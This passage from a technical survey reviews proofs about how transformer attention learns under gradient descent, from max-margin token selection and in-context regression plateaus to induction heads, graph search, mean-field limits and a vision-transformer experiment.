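−log s_y = log(e^(a₁) + … + e^(a_T)) − a_y − log m.

The first term is convex in the logits and the second is linear. This requires all copies of a token to have the same logit, which they do here because the model has no information about position. The problem is then essentially logistic regression on data that are only partly separable.

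The result depends on strong assumptions. The scores of 1 and 0 require the token vectors to be linearly independent, so the model needs at least as many dimensions as there are tokens in the vocabulary. The original transformer had 512 dimensions but a vocabulary of tens of thousands of word fragments. The result also assumes that the next token already appears in the input, but real text often continues with a word that hasn't appeared yet.

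The choice of loss matters too, even in the three-sequence corpus. The linear loss −s_y gives all the attention to a, since a is correct more often. The logistic loss log(1 + e^(−s_y)) does the same, because its slope at s_y = 0 is only 1.86 times its slope at s_y = 1, less than the factor of two needed to offset a's two-to-one majority. The squared loss (1 − s_y)² gives 2/3 and 1/3 again. Li and colleagues extend the SVM result to other losses for the regularisation path, assuming that the finite part has a bounded set of minimisers. The linear and logistic losses violate that assumption here. In experiments with a more general output layer, gradient descent with either squared loss or cross-entropy aligned better with locally optimal solutions than with the global one.

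### In-context regression and its plateaus

In regression the model has to match a target number, so the best weights can be finite. The contrast with cross-entropy also appears in models without attention. *Diagonalizing the Softmax* (Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis, 2025) compares squared loss and cross-entropy in a two-layer linear network. With squared loss, from suitable starting points, each singular value of the product of the weight matrices rises along an S-shaped curve to a finite target. With cross-entropy the weights grow without bound, and from some starting points training can stay near a saddle point for an arbitrarily long time.

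The standard regression task for attention is in-context linear regression. Each input contains N example pairs (x_n, y_n) and a new point x_q. The rule y = w·x uses a different w in every input, so the model must infer w from the examples and apply it to x_q. Linear attention, which omits the softmax, computes β = (1/N) Σ y_n x_n and predicts vβ·(Ux_q), where U comes from the key-query matrix and the number v from the value weights. With several heads, the predictions add up. If the points have covariance Λ, the best choice is

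vU = (Λ + (Λ + tr(Λ) I)/N)⁻¹.

For long inputs this approaches Λ⁻¹, and the prediction approaches that of least squares.

*Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2025) works out how gradient flow gets there. If the key-query matrix is trained directly, each head contains a product of two trained factors, and gradient flow has only two kinds of stationary point, the origin and the global minima. As in the earlier example with a product of two numbers, when the initial weights are small, the loss plateaus and then drops suddenly, and the model learns the whole task during that drop.

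With Λ = I, four dimensions and N = 31, the exact solution for starting weights of size 0.01 reaches 10% of its final value after 1.9 time units and 90% after 3.0. Starting weights ten times smaller lengthen the plateau by 1.15 time units but don't change the steepness of the drop.

When keys and queries are trained separately, with one key vector k and one query vector q per head, each head computes vβ·k(q·x_q), a product of three trained factors. Training can then stall at 2^d different functions, one for each subset of the d eigenvectors of Λ. From a small initialization, the heads learn the eigenvectors one at a time, largest variance first.

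The order follows from the growth rate near the origin. If v and the lengths of k and q all equal a small number x, and k and q point along an eigenvector with variance λ, then dx/dt ≈ λ²x². Starting from x₀, x grows sharply at about time 1/(λ²x₀). Zhang and colleagues ran one experiment with variances of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and N = 31. Their formula for the stationary points gives the following plateaus, and the last column estimates the escape times for x₀ = 0.1.

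| Eigenvectors learned | Loss on the plateau | Next one takes off at about |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 62 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 111 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 250 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 0.14 | – |

On the plateau after m drops, the model performs principal component regression, which uses only the m directions in which the inputs vary most. Stopping training early therefore yields a usable but cruder algorithm. If each head has several key and query vectors, they share one value weight, which shortens some plateaus. Zhang and colleagues saw the same contrast between one drop and several when they restored the softmax.

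The plateaus come from multiplying trained weight matrices together. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, Bai and Huang (2026) fix the value matrix and train only a merged key-query matrix, on P training inputs. The loss is then quadratic in the weights, so there is no saddle point at the origin, and the error along each eigenvector of the Hessian decays exponentially at a rate equal to its eigenvalue. If P is smaller than the number of weights, d(d + 1), some eigenvalues are zero, and without weight decay the solution depends on the starting point, as in ordinary least squares.

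*Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning* (2024) describes the point to which gradient flow converges when softmax attention is trained on in-context regression, and shows that this point is optimal for a single regression task. Softmax has no particular advantage here, since linear attention ended with a lower error in the experiments of *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime*, although the difference narrowed as the inputs grew longer.

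### Preconditioning the slow directions

The long plateaus come from directions in which the inputs vary little. Goel and colleagues shorten them by preconditioning, which rescales the gradient differently in different directions. Their task is simpler than in-context regression because the same linear map Φ applies to all the data. The model should map each token x to Φx, and the targets contain noise.

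Suppose the tokens are Gaussian with mean zero and covariance Σ, and the query x gives token x′ the logit x′ᵀWx. Weighting a Gaussian density by the exponential of a linear function shifts its mean without changing its shape. With infinitely many tokens, the attention average is therefore exactly ΣWx. A layer with value matrix V and a residual connection outputs x + VΣWx.

In one dimension with variance s, the loss above the noise is

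½(s^(3/2) vw − (φ − 1)s^(1/2))².

Near the origin, v and w grow at a rate proportional to s². A coordinate with variance 0.01 therefore learns 10,000 times more slowly than one with variance 1. If we absorb the factor s^(3/2) into new variables and run gradient descent on those, the rate is proportional to s^(1/2), and the slow coordinate is only 10 times slower.

Goel and colleagues' algorithm, Hera, does this for matrices, using the covariance of the tokens that enter each layer. It also keeps attention from saturating by fixing the overall scale of the logits and using the value matrix to set the size of the output.

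The convergence theorem applies to a variant called Hera-PSD. From a small random start, the error above the noise level falls exponentially with the number of steps, down to a floor of order 1/n for n training tokens, up to logarithmic factors. The proof assumes Gaussian tokens and requires the matrix (Φ − I)Σ^(1/2) to be symmetric with positive eigenvalues. Hera itself has no convergence guarantee, though it did better in practice. Goel and colleagues trained models to forecast a nonlinear system in a small experiment they call a proof of concept. After the same number of steps, Hera's test error was 98.1% lower than AdamW's and 97.7% lower than Muon's.

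### When softmax acts linearly and when it selects

Gaussian tokens make softmax easy to analyse by removing its ability to select. Gabet, Boursier and Boyer (2026), in *Softmax Attention on Gaussian Mixtures*, bring selection back by drawing the tokens from several Gaussian clusters. Let cluster k have proportion π_k and mean m_k, and let all clusters have covariance Γ. For a query z and an infinitely long input, the attention output is

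VΓWz + V(α₁(z)m₁ + α₂(z)m₂ + …),

where the weights α_k(z) are the softmax of log π_k + m_k·Wz. The first term is linear in the query. The second chooses among the clusters, and the choice depends on the query.

Some tasks don't need the second term. If the model classifies points from two overlapping clusters, the best score is a linear function of the point. The layer computes a linear function plus a sigmoid term, rσ(s₀ + s·x), so training has to remove the sigmoid term or make it constant. Gabet and colleagues study this task with the logistic loss, whose best score is finite because the classes overlap. Unless the two cluster means are mirror images of each other, every stationary point is either a global minimum or a saddle with a direction of descent.

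That doesn't guarantee convergence, because the weights can also diverge while the predictions approach the best ones, with r growing and s shrinking so that the sigmoid acts almost linearly. Gabet and colleagues prove exponential convergence from starting points close to one family of optimal weights. For equally common classes with mirror-image means, they also prove it from a restricted set of starting points further away.

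Removing noise from clustered data does require selection. Suppose clean values come equally often from two clusters, centred at 3 and −3 with variance 1, and we observe them with added noise of variance 1. The best estimate of the clean value behind an observation z is

z/2 + 1.5 tanh(1.5z).

The optimal estimate has a mean squared error of about 0.62. The best linear estimate has an error of 0.91, and linear attention can't improve on that here with any number of heads. One softmax head with W = V = ½ attains the optimum in this example, but in general the optimal estimate requires two heads.

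With these finite weights, attention selects one cluster for some queries and mixes clusters for others. It puts 99.8% of the cluster weight on the right-hand cluster for an observation of 2, but only 65% for an observation of 0.2. Each cluster's share equals the probability that the observation came from that cluster.

### One informative token among many

The same principle explains single-location regression, a task that looks like pure selection because the target depends on one token at a random position. *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention* (Duranthon, Marion and colleagues, 2025) analyses this task. In one version, the relevant token is shifted along a hidden direction k*, by an amount that grows with the signal strength ν. A second hidden direction v* determines the target from the token.

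Under squared loss, the best prediction is the expected target given the input. This is an average over tokens, each weighted by the probability that it is the informative one. By Bayes' rule, these probabilities are a softmax whose logits are √ν times the tokens' normalised projections on k*. The optimal key vector is therefore √ν k*, which is finite.

If two tokens' projections differ by 0.5, the better candidate gets 62% of the attention at ν = 1 and 99.3% at ν = 100. The weights diverge and attention selects a single token only in the limit where the signal removes all uncertainty.

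Linear attention can't reach this optimum even with unlimited data. When the number of training examples is proportional to the dimension, softmax attention also falls short of the best possible error but still beats linear attention. Duranthon and colleagues derive the finite-data errors with the replica method from statistical physics, which Goel and colleagues point out is not rigorous. Simulations with gradient-based training agree with the predictions.

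### Key-query matrices of high rank

Single-location regression has one hidden key direction, but the key-query matrix of a real attention head can have a rank that grows with the dimension d. *High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Attention-Indexed Models* (Xu, Sagitova and colleagues, 2026) studies that case with a fixed number of Gaussian tokens. The loss can depend in any smooth way on the logits x_iᵀSx_j/√d, where S is the matrix to be learned. A fixed matrix S* can generate the targets.

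For large d, no single direction dominates the logits, and the logits are jointly Gaussian. The expected loss then depends on only a few numbers, such as the traces of S, SSᵀ and SS*, however many entries S has.

Training is harder to summarise. Take the simple loss ¼‖S − S*‖² with S = WWᵀ. Gradient flow on W gives

dS/dt = S*S + SS* − 2S².

The rate of change of the trace of S² then depends on the traces of S²S* and S³. Their rates of change depend on traces of products of four matrices, and so on without end. Xu and colleagues prove that stochastic gradient descent on fresh data follows such an infinite system as d grows, and that truncating it causes an error that shrinks exponentially with the number of terms kept.

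They also study how many samples training needs before S resembles S* better than chance. When S is trained directly, it can stay stuck at an uninformative starting point if the loss provides no first-order information about S*. With S = WWᵀ, about d² log d samples are enough under a mild condition, or roughly 7 million for d = 1,000, ignoring constants. This form rules out negative eigenvalues, which breaks the symmetry that traps direct training. Training with separate keys and queries, S = UVᵀ, falls between these two cases. The average logit changes first, and quickly, but learning follows on the same scale only if that change breaks the symmetry.

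### What tips the balance

In most of these cases, we can test whether attention should settle on a single token in each sequence by shifting a little of it to another token. If every shift that the weights can produce raises the average loss, selecting one token is at least locally optimal. If some shift lowers the loss, the best attention is a mixture.

With a linear output layer and a decreasing loss, moving attention to a worse token always increases a sequence's loss. A mixture can then be optimal only if sequences that share a query favour different tokens, as in the corpus with a, b and c, and the loss is steep enough where attention on the correct token is low. With a nonlinear output layer or a numerical target, a mixture can be optimal even for a single sequence. Under squared loss, uncertainty about which token matters can also make a mixture optimal.

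Squared loss alone doesn't make attention mix tokens. In *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, the weights diverge as they do in classification, because the target is essentially a copy of one identifiable token.

The mixture also determines what happens to the weights. If every token keeps some attention, the weights can converge to a finite point. If some tokens must drop to zero attention, part of W has to grow without bound, and a margin problem describes that part. When selection and mixing fit the data equally well, the outcome depends on the training dynamics instead of this test. In the model of Varre and colleagues, those dynamics favour concentration.

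## What has been proved about transformers with more than one layer?

The one-layer theorems take as given the token vectors, the score of each token, and the existence of weights that separate the best tokens from the rest. In a deeper transformer, training changes all three. As an upper layer's inputs change, so does the set of tokens it can separate. The upper layers determine how a lower layer's attention affects the output, so they also determine its token scores. Tarzanagh and colleagues suggested in 2023 that a transformer might be interpreted as a hierarchy of SVMs, each separating and selecting the best tokens at its own level. Proving this would require showing that the layers settle on compatible selections while all of them are still learning.

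### Two layers that set each other's task

Copying from context is a simple task that needs two layers. Given the sequence *a b c a*, the model should output *b*, because *b* followed *a* earlier. Comparing the last token with the earlier ones finds the first *a*, which is one position before *b*. The model can find *b* if each position also stores the token before it.

Suppose the lower layer writes these records by giving, at each position, a share r of its attention to the previous token and 1 − r to the current token. The token vectors are orthonormal, and a start marker s precedes the first a. The upper layer compares each record with the last token, a, and multiplies the match by a trainable number w to get a logit.

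| Position | Record | Match with a |
|---|---|---|
| First a | r s + (1 − r) a | 1 − r |
| b | r a + (1 − r) b | r |
| c | r b + (1 − r) c | 0 |

To select b, the attention SVM of the upper layer requires

w(2r − 1) ≥ 1 (against a) and wr ≥ 1 (against c).

For r ≤ ½, no w meets both constraints. For r > ½, the solution is w = 1/(2r − 1), which is 5 at r = 0.6 and 1.25 at r = 0.9. The upper layer's problem therefore has no solution until the lower layer has partly learned its task. The lower layer also depends on the upper one, because the sign of w determines the lower layer's optimal token. At the position of b, attending to the previous token helps if w is positive and hurts if w is negative.

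To follow joint training exactly, leave out c and set r = σ(p), where p is the logit gap in the lower layer. The gap in the upper layer is then w tanh(p/2). Under gradient flow on any loss that decreases with this gap, w² − 2 cosh p stays constant. From small, equal starting values, w is therefore close to 2 sinh(p/2) throughout training. With the linear loss and a start at w = p = 0.01, training proceeds as follows:

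| Time | Lower attention on the previous token | w | Upper attention on b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.01 | 50% |
| 38 | 73% | 1.0 | 62% |
| 49 | 88% | 2.4 | 86% |
| 98 | 95% | 4.3 | 98% |
| 1,155 | 98.2% | 7.3 | 99.9% |
| 10¹² | 99.87% | 27.7 | almost 100% |

As with the product of two numbers, the run starts near a saddle point and has a plateau. The plateau lasts 18 time units longer if the starting values are ten times smaller. If the lower layer is fixed at r = 1, there is no plateau, and the upper layer's attention on b reaches 86% at time 9.4.

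Late in training, w grows like log t, as in the one-layer theory, but p grows only like 2 log log t. The lower layer still misdirects about 1/w² of its attention, which lowers the upper logit gap by about 2/w. This reduction tends to zero, so the upper layer's inputs settle fast enough here, even though w grows without bound.

The end state fits a hierarchy of SVMs, since each layer selects one token. But the one-layer theorems could not have predicted it from the data alone, because each layer's selection depends on the other layer's starting point. For example, if w and p both start slightly negative, the lower layer learns to make each token attend to itself and the upper layer learns to avoid matches, which also selects b as long as c is absent. The lower layer also does not grow at the one-layer rate.

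### Learning to copy from the context

In a trained transformer, the lower part of this mechanism is called a previous-token head and the upper part an induction head. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* cites earlier work that found such pairs in language models with 13 million to 13 billion parameters, where they appeared at the same time as sharp drops in training loss.

In 2024, Eshaan Nichani, Alex Damian and Jason Lee gave an early proof that gradient descent can build the pair. In their task, each token depends on a "parent" at some earlier position. The parent positions are the same in every sequence, but the probabilities linking parent and child are redrawn for each one, so the model has to estimate them from the context. In a simplified two-layer transformer, the gradient for the first layer's attention between two positions is larger when their tokens share more information. A token shares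 the most information with its parent, because information can only be lost along a chain of dependencies. The first layer therefore learns to attend to parents. If every token's parent is the token just before it, this layer becomes a previous-token head and the second layer becomes an induction head.

Nichani and colleagues trained the first layer before the second, which avoids the difficulty of both layers changing at once, as they do in ordinary training. In the two-layer example above, if w stays at a small positive value while p is trained, r tends to one. Training w is then a one-layer problem.

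*Gaussian Match-and-Copy* studies the same circuit with continuous tokens. The context consists of independent Gaussian vectors, and the last token is correlated with one of them at a random position. The target is a linear function of the vector that follows the match, plus noise. Since every context token has the same distribution, the model can't identify the match by its size or average, or memorise which vector follows which.

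When all the weights of two-layer transformers were trained, the loss plateaued, dropped suddenly and then plateaued again. The attention patterns of a previous-token head and an induction head appeared during the drop, always with the previous-token head in the earlier layer. The pattern also appeared in models with up to 32 layers and contexts of up to 1,024 tokens. Poor training settings delayed the drop or prevented convergence, but every model that solved the task had formed this two-head circuit.

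The theorem covers much less than these experiments. It assumes no noise, so the last token equals its match exactly, and it fixes the first layer as a perfect previous-token head, which is equivalent to shifting the second layer's keys by one position. It also fixes the value matrix at its correct value, and gradient descent trains only the second layer's merged key-query matrix. Mathematically, this is the one-layer problem behind the maximum-margin result described earlier.

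That result also requires the training loss to tend to zero and the squared gradients to have a finite sum. The data must satisfy a geometric condition that rules out a perfect fit with finite weights. The paper proves that this condition holds with high probability when the tokens have enough dimensions relative to the number of wrong candidates. Finally, the gradient of the squared loss contains products of errors from different tokens, which have no counterpart in logistic regression, and the proof assumes that these products become negligible.

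The paper checked these conditions on one successful run. In other configurations, the cosine between W and the predicted direction was generally only 0.8 to 0.95 when training stopped. It is unclear whether W was converging slowly to the predicted direction in those runs or moving towards a different one, such as a locally optimal direction.

With the first layer fixed, the theorem cannot explain the sudden drop in the loss, which the paper lists as an open question. The example with w and p suggests why, since its plateau comes from two layers that each need the other to start learning, and it disappears when one is fixed.

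### Learning to search a graph

Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, studied a task with many steps. The prompt gives the edges of a directed graph, a starting node and a target. The model has to find a path by depth-first search, writing down each node it visits. From the current node it moves to an unvisited child. If there is none, it returns to the parent, the node from which it first reached the current node.

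A single layer is inefficient at this task for the same reason as in copying. An edge from u to v appears in the prompt as two separate tokens, so a head that matches the current node u retrieves u instead of v. Ma and Sojoudi prove that, for graphs with N nodes and many edges, the product of the number of heads, the width and the numerical precision must be of order N² with one layer, but only N log N with two. For N = 1,000, ignoring constants, the product is a million with one layer and about ten thousand with two.

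In their two-layer model, the first layer copies the preceding token into each position, so when u precedes v, the token for v also holds u. The second layer has two heads. The forward head finds the edges that leave the current node, raises the score of each destination, and lowers the score of each node already visited. The backtracking head raises the parent's score by a smaller amount. If node 1 has children 2 and 3 and the search has just returned from node 2, the increase and decrease in node 2's score cancel, node 3 keeps its full increase, and the parent of node 1 gets a smaller one.

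In the training theorem, the first layer, the value matrices and the output layer stay fixed while gradient flow trains four N × N blocks of the second layer's key-query matrices. The second layer uses linear attention followed by the activation max(0, z), so it does not use softmax to select tokens. The model applies softmax only at the output, to turn the votes into probabilities for the next node.

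The training data come from one small graph, in which a path leads to a node with several children. The loss averages over every relabelling of the graph's nodes, so the gradient is symmetric across labels. If each of the four blocks starts with one value on its diagonal and another everywhere else, it keeps that form throughout training, which leaves only eight numbers to track.

Of these eight numbers, one stays constant and another falls to zero early on. Two grow like 2 log t and strengthen the forward head. In the backtracking head, two grow like (1 − 1/N) log t and two fall like −(1/N) log t, so the difference between a diagonal value and its off-diagonal counterpart grows like log t.

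The factor of two between the heads makes the correct move the most likely. An unvisited child has a logit of about 2 log t and the parent has one of about log t, so the parent's probability relative to the child's is about e^(−log t) = 1/t. If no unvisited child remains, the parent's logit is still log t and the others are near zero, so the probability of a wrong move is again of order 1/t. The error falls more slowly, like t^(−(N−1)/N), for a return to the starting node, which training never includes.

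Although training uses a single graph shape, the theorem bounds the error on every directed graph with N nodes. Ma and Sojoudi also prove all their theorems in the proof-checking language Lean. For 16 nodes, training the full matrices gave growth rates of 1.97 and 2.00 times log t for the forward head and 0.99 times log t for the backtracking head. They tested the model on more than 64,000 search states from 300 random graphs. From about time 40, it chose a correct move in every state except those where the current node had an edge back to its parent. In those states both heads favor the parent, and the model did not choose correctly in all of them until about time 20,000.

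The theorem requires initial values of order 1/N² or smaller, and two of the blocks must start with larger values on the diagonal than elsewhere. If all entries start equal, the input to the activation max(0, z) is exactly zero, where its slope is undefined. Under the common convention that the slope there is zero, the backtracking head never starts to learn.

Exact symmetry seems less important. With only 128 random relabellings per step, some of the trained matrices moved away from the symmetric form early in training, by a relative distance of up to 0.9, but later returned to within 0.0006 of it. The theorem does not cover this return because it assumes an exact average over relabellings.

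Ma and Sojoudi also construct deeper transformers that look further ahead before each move. With k layers, the model can check whether the target lies within 1 + 2^(k−3) steps, which is 3 for four layers and 129 for ten. These results prove that suitable weights exist, but the theorem about training covers only two-layer models with one layer fixed.

### When each layer has its own teacher

If a lower layer had its own training target, the upper layers could not change its scores. *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn a Class of Teacher Models* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analyses one softmax layer that learns to imitate a fixed "teacher". The teacher averages K chosen positions out of D, multiplies the result by a matrix and may apply an activation such as max(0, z). Convolution with average pooling is one such teacher.

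The value and key-query matrices both start at zero and train together on an unlimited supply of Gaussian inputs. The attention probabilities depend only on the tokens' positions. As in graph search, symmetry reduces training to a few numbers, here three. One scales the value matrix and converges to its correct value. The other two set the logit gap between the chosen positions and the rest. This gap grows like ½ log t, so attention on the rest falls like 1/√t and the squared error falls like 1/t.

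The theorem gives upper and lower bounds on the excess loss, both proportional to KD⁴/(ηt), where D is the number of positions, η is the step size and t is the number of steps. Since η can be at most of order D^(−5/2), doubling the number of positions at the largest permitted step size multiplies the number of steps needed to reach a given excess loss by about 90.

In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained the transformer layer to match the first-layer outputs of a convolutional network that had been trained on handwritten digits. The cosine similarity between the learned and target value matrices rose above 0.9. The attention patterns also matched, except at the image borders, where the mostly blank patches provide little to learn from.

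Repeating this procedure layer by layer would avoid the problem of changing scores. But ordinary training provides a target only for the final output. The theorem also requires the inputs to be independent Gaussian vectors, and the inputs of a second layer would not be.

### Infinitely many heads and layers

The results for any number of layers start from a different simplification. Suppose a layer averages the outputs of H attention heads, where head h has parameters θ_h:

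(1/H)(A(x; θ₁) + … + A(x; θ_H)).

In the mean-field limit, the number of heads H goes to infinity, and a probability distribution ρ over head parameters replaces the list of heads. Gradient descent changes each head's parameters slightly at each step, so in the limit it changes ρ.

The number of layers, L, can also be taken to infinity. If each layer has a residual connection and adds only 1/L of its attention output, then each layer changes a token's representation only slightly when L is large. In the limit, the representation changes with depth according to a differential equation. The layers no longer have to be analysed one at a time, but the tokens still depend on one another through attention at every depth.

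In this limit, a single layer is easy to train when the loss is convex in the prediction. If we mix two populations of heads half and half, the output is the average of their two outputs. The prediction is therefore linear in the distribution of heads ρ, apart from a constant due to the residual connection, so the loss is convex in ρ. It need not be convex in the parameters of any single head.

Liu and Herty (2026), in *A Mean-Field Theory of Transformers*, use this convexity to prove that training a single layer converges from every starting distribution. Training includes random noise and a penalty on large weights, and the loss plus the terms for both falls exponentially fast to its minimum. The rate depends on a log-Sobolev inequality, which keeps the noisy heads from getting stuck for long in separate regions. The inequality holds if the penalty is strong enough.

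Adding a second layer can make the loss non-convex even when there is only one token to attend to. Suppose that token is a single number x, and let m be the average value weight of the heads. One layer with a residual connection outputs (1 + m)x, and two layers that share the same heads output (1 + m)²x. If the target is x, the one-layer loss is convex in m, and only m = 0 fits perfectly. With two layers, populations of heads with m = 0 and m = −2 both fit perfectly, but an equal mixture of the two has m = −1 and outputs zero.

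### The neural tangent kernel

For deep models the proofs use the neural tangent kernel, which measures how training on one example changes the model's predictions. For inputs X_i and X_j, its entry is the dot product of two gradients with respect to the parameters,

K_ij = ∇f(X_i)·∇f(X_j).

If r is the vector of prediction errors and the loss is ½‖r‖², gradient flow gives

dL/dt = −rᵀKr ≤ −2λL,

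where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of K. As long as λ stays above a positive constant, the loss falls exponentially to zero, whatever the shape of the loss elsewhere.

In the earlier example, L = ½(kq − 1)², the kernel is k² + q². It is zero at the saddle point, so it gives no guarantee there. At k = 1 and q = 0, the model also outputs zero, but the kernel is 1 and training starts at once.

The kernel changes during training, so a proof must show that it stays positive. If the loss falls exponentially, the parameters travel a total distance of at most a constant times √L(0)/λ. The guarantee is local because it requires an initial loss small enough to keep the parameters close to their starting point, where the kernel is still positive.

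*Training Infinitely Deep and Wide Transformers* (Barboni, de Hoop and colleagues, 2026) proves such a result for softmax attention in the limit of infinitely many layers and heads. Each depth has its own distribution of heads, and all depths train together. The layers have residual connections but no MLPs. The paper fixes the key matrix at the identity, which doesn't limit the functions that the layer can compute, and adds a trainable bias to each query.

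Let λ₀ be the smallest eigenvalue of the part of the initial kernel that comes from the value matrices, averaged over depth, and let n be the number of training sequences. If λ₀ is positive and the initial loss is below Cn⁻³λ₀³, then

L(t) ≤ L(0) exp(−Cλ₀t/n),

and the distribution of heads converges. The constant C depends on the size of the initial weights. With ten times as many sequences and the same λ₀, the initial loss must be a thousand times smaller.

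When is λ₀ positive? For a set of tokens y₁, …, y_T and a query vector u, define

Λ(u) = log((e^(u·y₁) + … + e^(u·y_T))/T).

The gradient of Λ with respect to u is the attention-weighted average of the tokens. Barboni and colleagues prove that, if the initial heads have sufficiently varied queries, the kernel is positive exactly when the functions Λ, one for each training sequence, are linearly independent even after we ignore linear and constant terms. Finite sets of tokens drawn at random from a continuous distribution meet this independence condition with probability one.

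Infinite Gaussian sets of tokens with the same covariance do not. Their functions Λ have the same quadratic term and differ only in their linear terms. In this case, softmax acts as a linear function of the query.

The condition on the initial loss is harder to meet. One convenient initialization sets all value matrices to zero and chooses the queries at random, which corresponds to k = 1 and q = 0 in the product example. The network then leaves every token unchanged, so the initial squared loss depends only on how far the targets are from the input tokens. The theorem covers tasks where this distance is already small.

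Liu and Herty obtain a similar local result for deep transformers in which all layers share the same distribution of heads. They assume squared loss, a positive kernel at initialization and a small enough initial loss, and no longer add noise. They also assume, without verifying it, that the kernel changes smoothly with the distribution of heads. They say the gap between their two theorems leaves open whether deep transformers in this limit converge from every initialization or whether composing layers creates bad local minima.

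These theorems give little information about token selection. The kernel argument keeps the weights near their starting values, so attention need not become concentrated. The global theorem for one layer relies on a penalty that keeps the weights finite. The SVM results describe weights that grow without bound, which is almost the opposite kind of training.

Goel and colleagues' theorem for softmax layers trained together is one of the few that don't require a small initial loss. Their Gaussian tokens make each layer linear, so each layer's outputs are also Gaussian, and the problem for the next layer is of the same kind.

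### Margins in deep networks without softmax

Theorems about homogeneous and nearly homogeneous networks avoid the composition problem by treating all parameters as one vector. The theorem of Cai and colleagues needs no result about individual layers, but applying it requires knowing how fast the output grows when all the parameters grow together.

A network is nearly homogeneous of order M if, for large θ, it behaves like an exactly homogeneous function plus an error that grows more slowly. The precise condition is

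|∇f(θ)·θ − M f(θ)| ≤ p′(‖θ‖),

where p is a polynomial of degree at most M, together with similar bounds on f and its gradient. For an exactly homogeneous network the left-hand side is zero. Training must also reach a loss below e^(−e(‖θ‖))/n, where e(‖θ‖) bounds the error and n is the number of examples. Every example then has a margin larger than the error. From that point on, under gradient flow with the exponential loss, the length of θ grows like (log t)^(1/M) and its direction converges. If the gradient is also nearly homogeneous, the limit is a KKT point of the margin problem for the exactly homogeneous part.

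The order grows quickly with depth. A linear attention layer has order 2 in its parameters and order 3 in its inputs, because the inputs enter as query, key and value. With a linear output layer on top, L such layers have order 3^L in their parameters. Residual connections do not change this. With two layers, M is 9, and if the length of θ followed its predicted rate exactly, it would grow by only 17% between t = 10³ and t = 10¹². With six layers, M is 729 and the growth would be 0.2%.

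The margin also settles slowly, so a deep network would take extremely long to approach the limit the theorem describes. The proof uses a smoothed margin, and the bound on the relative gap between it and the true margin shrinks like (log t)^(−1/M). For two layers, this factor is still 0.69 at t = 10¹².

The theorem excludes softmax attention because its output is bounded. But if training also changes the output vector v, the output is no longer bounded, so the conditions need checking again.

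Take the one-query model f = v·Xᵀsoftmax(XWz) with v and W both trained. Since f grows in proportion to v, the natural order is M = 1, for which p′ must be a constant. But the left-hand side of the condition is

|s₁(γ₁ − γ̄)a₁ + … + s_T(γ_T − γ̄)a_T|,

where a_t is the logit of token t, s_t its attention probability, γ_t = v·x_t and γ̄ the weighted average of the γ_t. If attention is split between tokens with different logits, this sum grows in proportion to v. No constant can bound it, so the condition fails.

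For M = 2, p′ may grow linearly, and f meets the bounds. But f grows only linearly along any direction, so its homogeneous part of order 2 is zero and the whole output counts as error. Under the second requirement, every example's margin would then have to be larger than |f|, which is impossible. Higher orders fail in the same way. Softmax attention with a trained output layer therefore doesn't qualify, even with a single layer.

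The table lists the main results. "Fixed" means that training does not change that part of the model.

| Result | Depth | What is trained | Main assumptions | What is proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nichani and colleagues (2024) | 2 | Both attention layers, one after the other | Simplified model; each token depends on one earlier token | The first layer finds the pattern of dependence |
| *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* | 2, first layer fixed | Merged key-query matrix of the second layer | Fixed values; no noise; loss tends to zero; further conditions on data and gradients | W converges to the maximum-margin direction |
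| Ma and Sojoudi | 2, first layer fixed | Key-query blocks of the second layer | Linear attention; fixed values; symmetric data and start | Search generalises to all graphs with N nodes |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1 | Value and key-query matrices | Attention by position only; Gaussian inputs; zero start | The layer recovers its teacher |
| Goel and colleagues (2026) | Any | Value and key-query matrices of all layers | Gaussian tokens; linear target; special optimiser | Convergence to near the noise level |
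| Barboni and colleagues | Infinite | Values, queries and query biases at every depth | Infinitely many heads; positive kernel; small initial loss | Exponential convergence to zero loss |
| Liu and Herty, one layer | 1 | Distribution of heads | Noise and a penalty on weights; log-Sobolev inequality | Exponential convergence from any start |
| Liu and Herty, deep | Infinite | One distribution of heads shared by all layers | Positive, smoothly changing kernel; small initial loss | Exponential convergence to zero loss |
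| Cai and colleagues (2025) | Any | All parameters | No softmax or normalisation layers; low loss already reached | Direction converges to a KKT point |

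## Do trained transformers behave as the theory predicts?

The one-layer theory makes three predictions that can be checked in a trained model: the attention weights keep growing, attention becomes sparse as they grow, and the direction of the key-query matrix W approaches that of an attention SVM solution. Growth and sparsity are well documented, even in very large models, but both can have other causes. Measuring the direction of W would test the theory best, but almost nobody has done it.

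### A vision transformer on CIFAR-10

Tarzanagh and colleagues trained a standard vision transformer, ViT-base, from scratch on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images. Training lasted 400 epochs (passes through the data) at a fixed learning rate of 0.003. The model divides each image into 256 patches and classifies it from the output at one extra token. They averaged this token's attention over the 12 heads and estimated how many patches shared it:

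1/(s₁² + … + s_T²).

This number is 256 for uniform attention and 1 when a single patch receives all the attention. Early in training, attention was spread over the image with no visible pattern. Later it concentrated on a few distinctive patches, while the Frobenius norm of W in the last layer grew.

This fits the theory, but the softmax alone would make sparsity and weight norm rise together. According to an inequality in *Learning Less Is More* (2026), giving one of N tokens at least 1 − ε of the attention requires logits that span a range of at least

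log((N − 1)(1 − ε)/ε).

Putting 99% of the attention on one of 256 patches requires a gap of at least 10.1 between the largest and smallest attention logits. If the token vectors do not get longer, W must be large to produce that gap, whatever caused the attention to become sparse.

Averaging over heads also hides what each head selects. If 12 heads each select a different patch, the measure is 12, the same as if every head spread its attention evenly over the same 12 patches. And the experiment did not compare W with an SVM solution, so it did not test the predicted direction of W.

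A norm curve that levels off would not refute the theory, because growth like log t looks much like a plateau. In a synthetic experiment by Tarzanagh and colleagues, the norm curve flattened under gradient descent with a constant step size because the gradients vanished.

### Attention sinks

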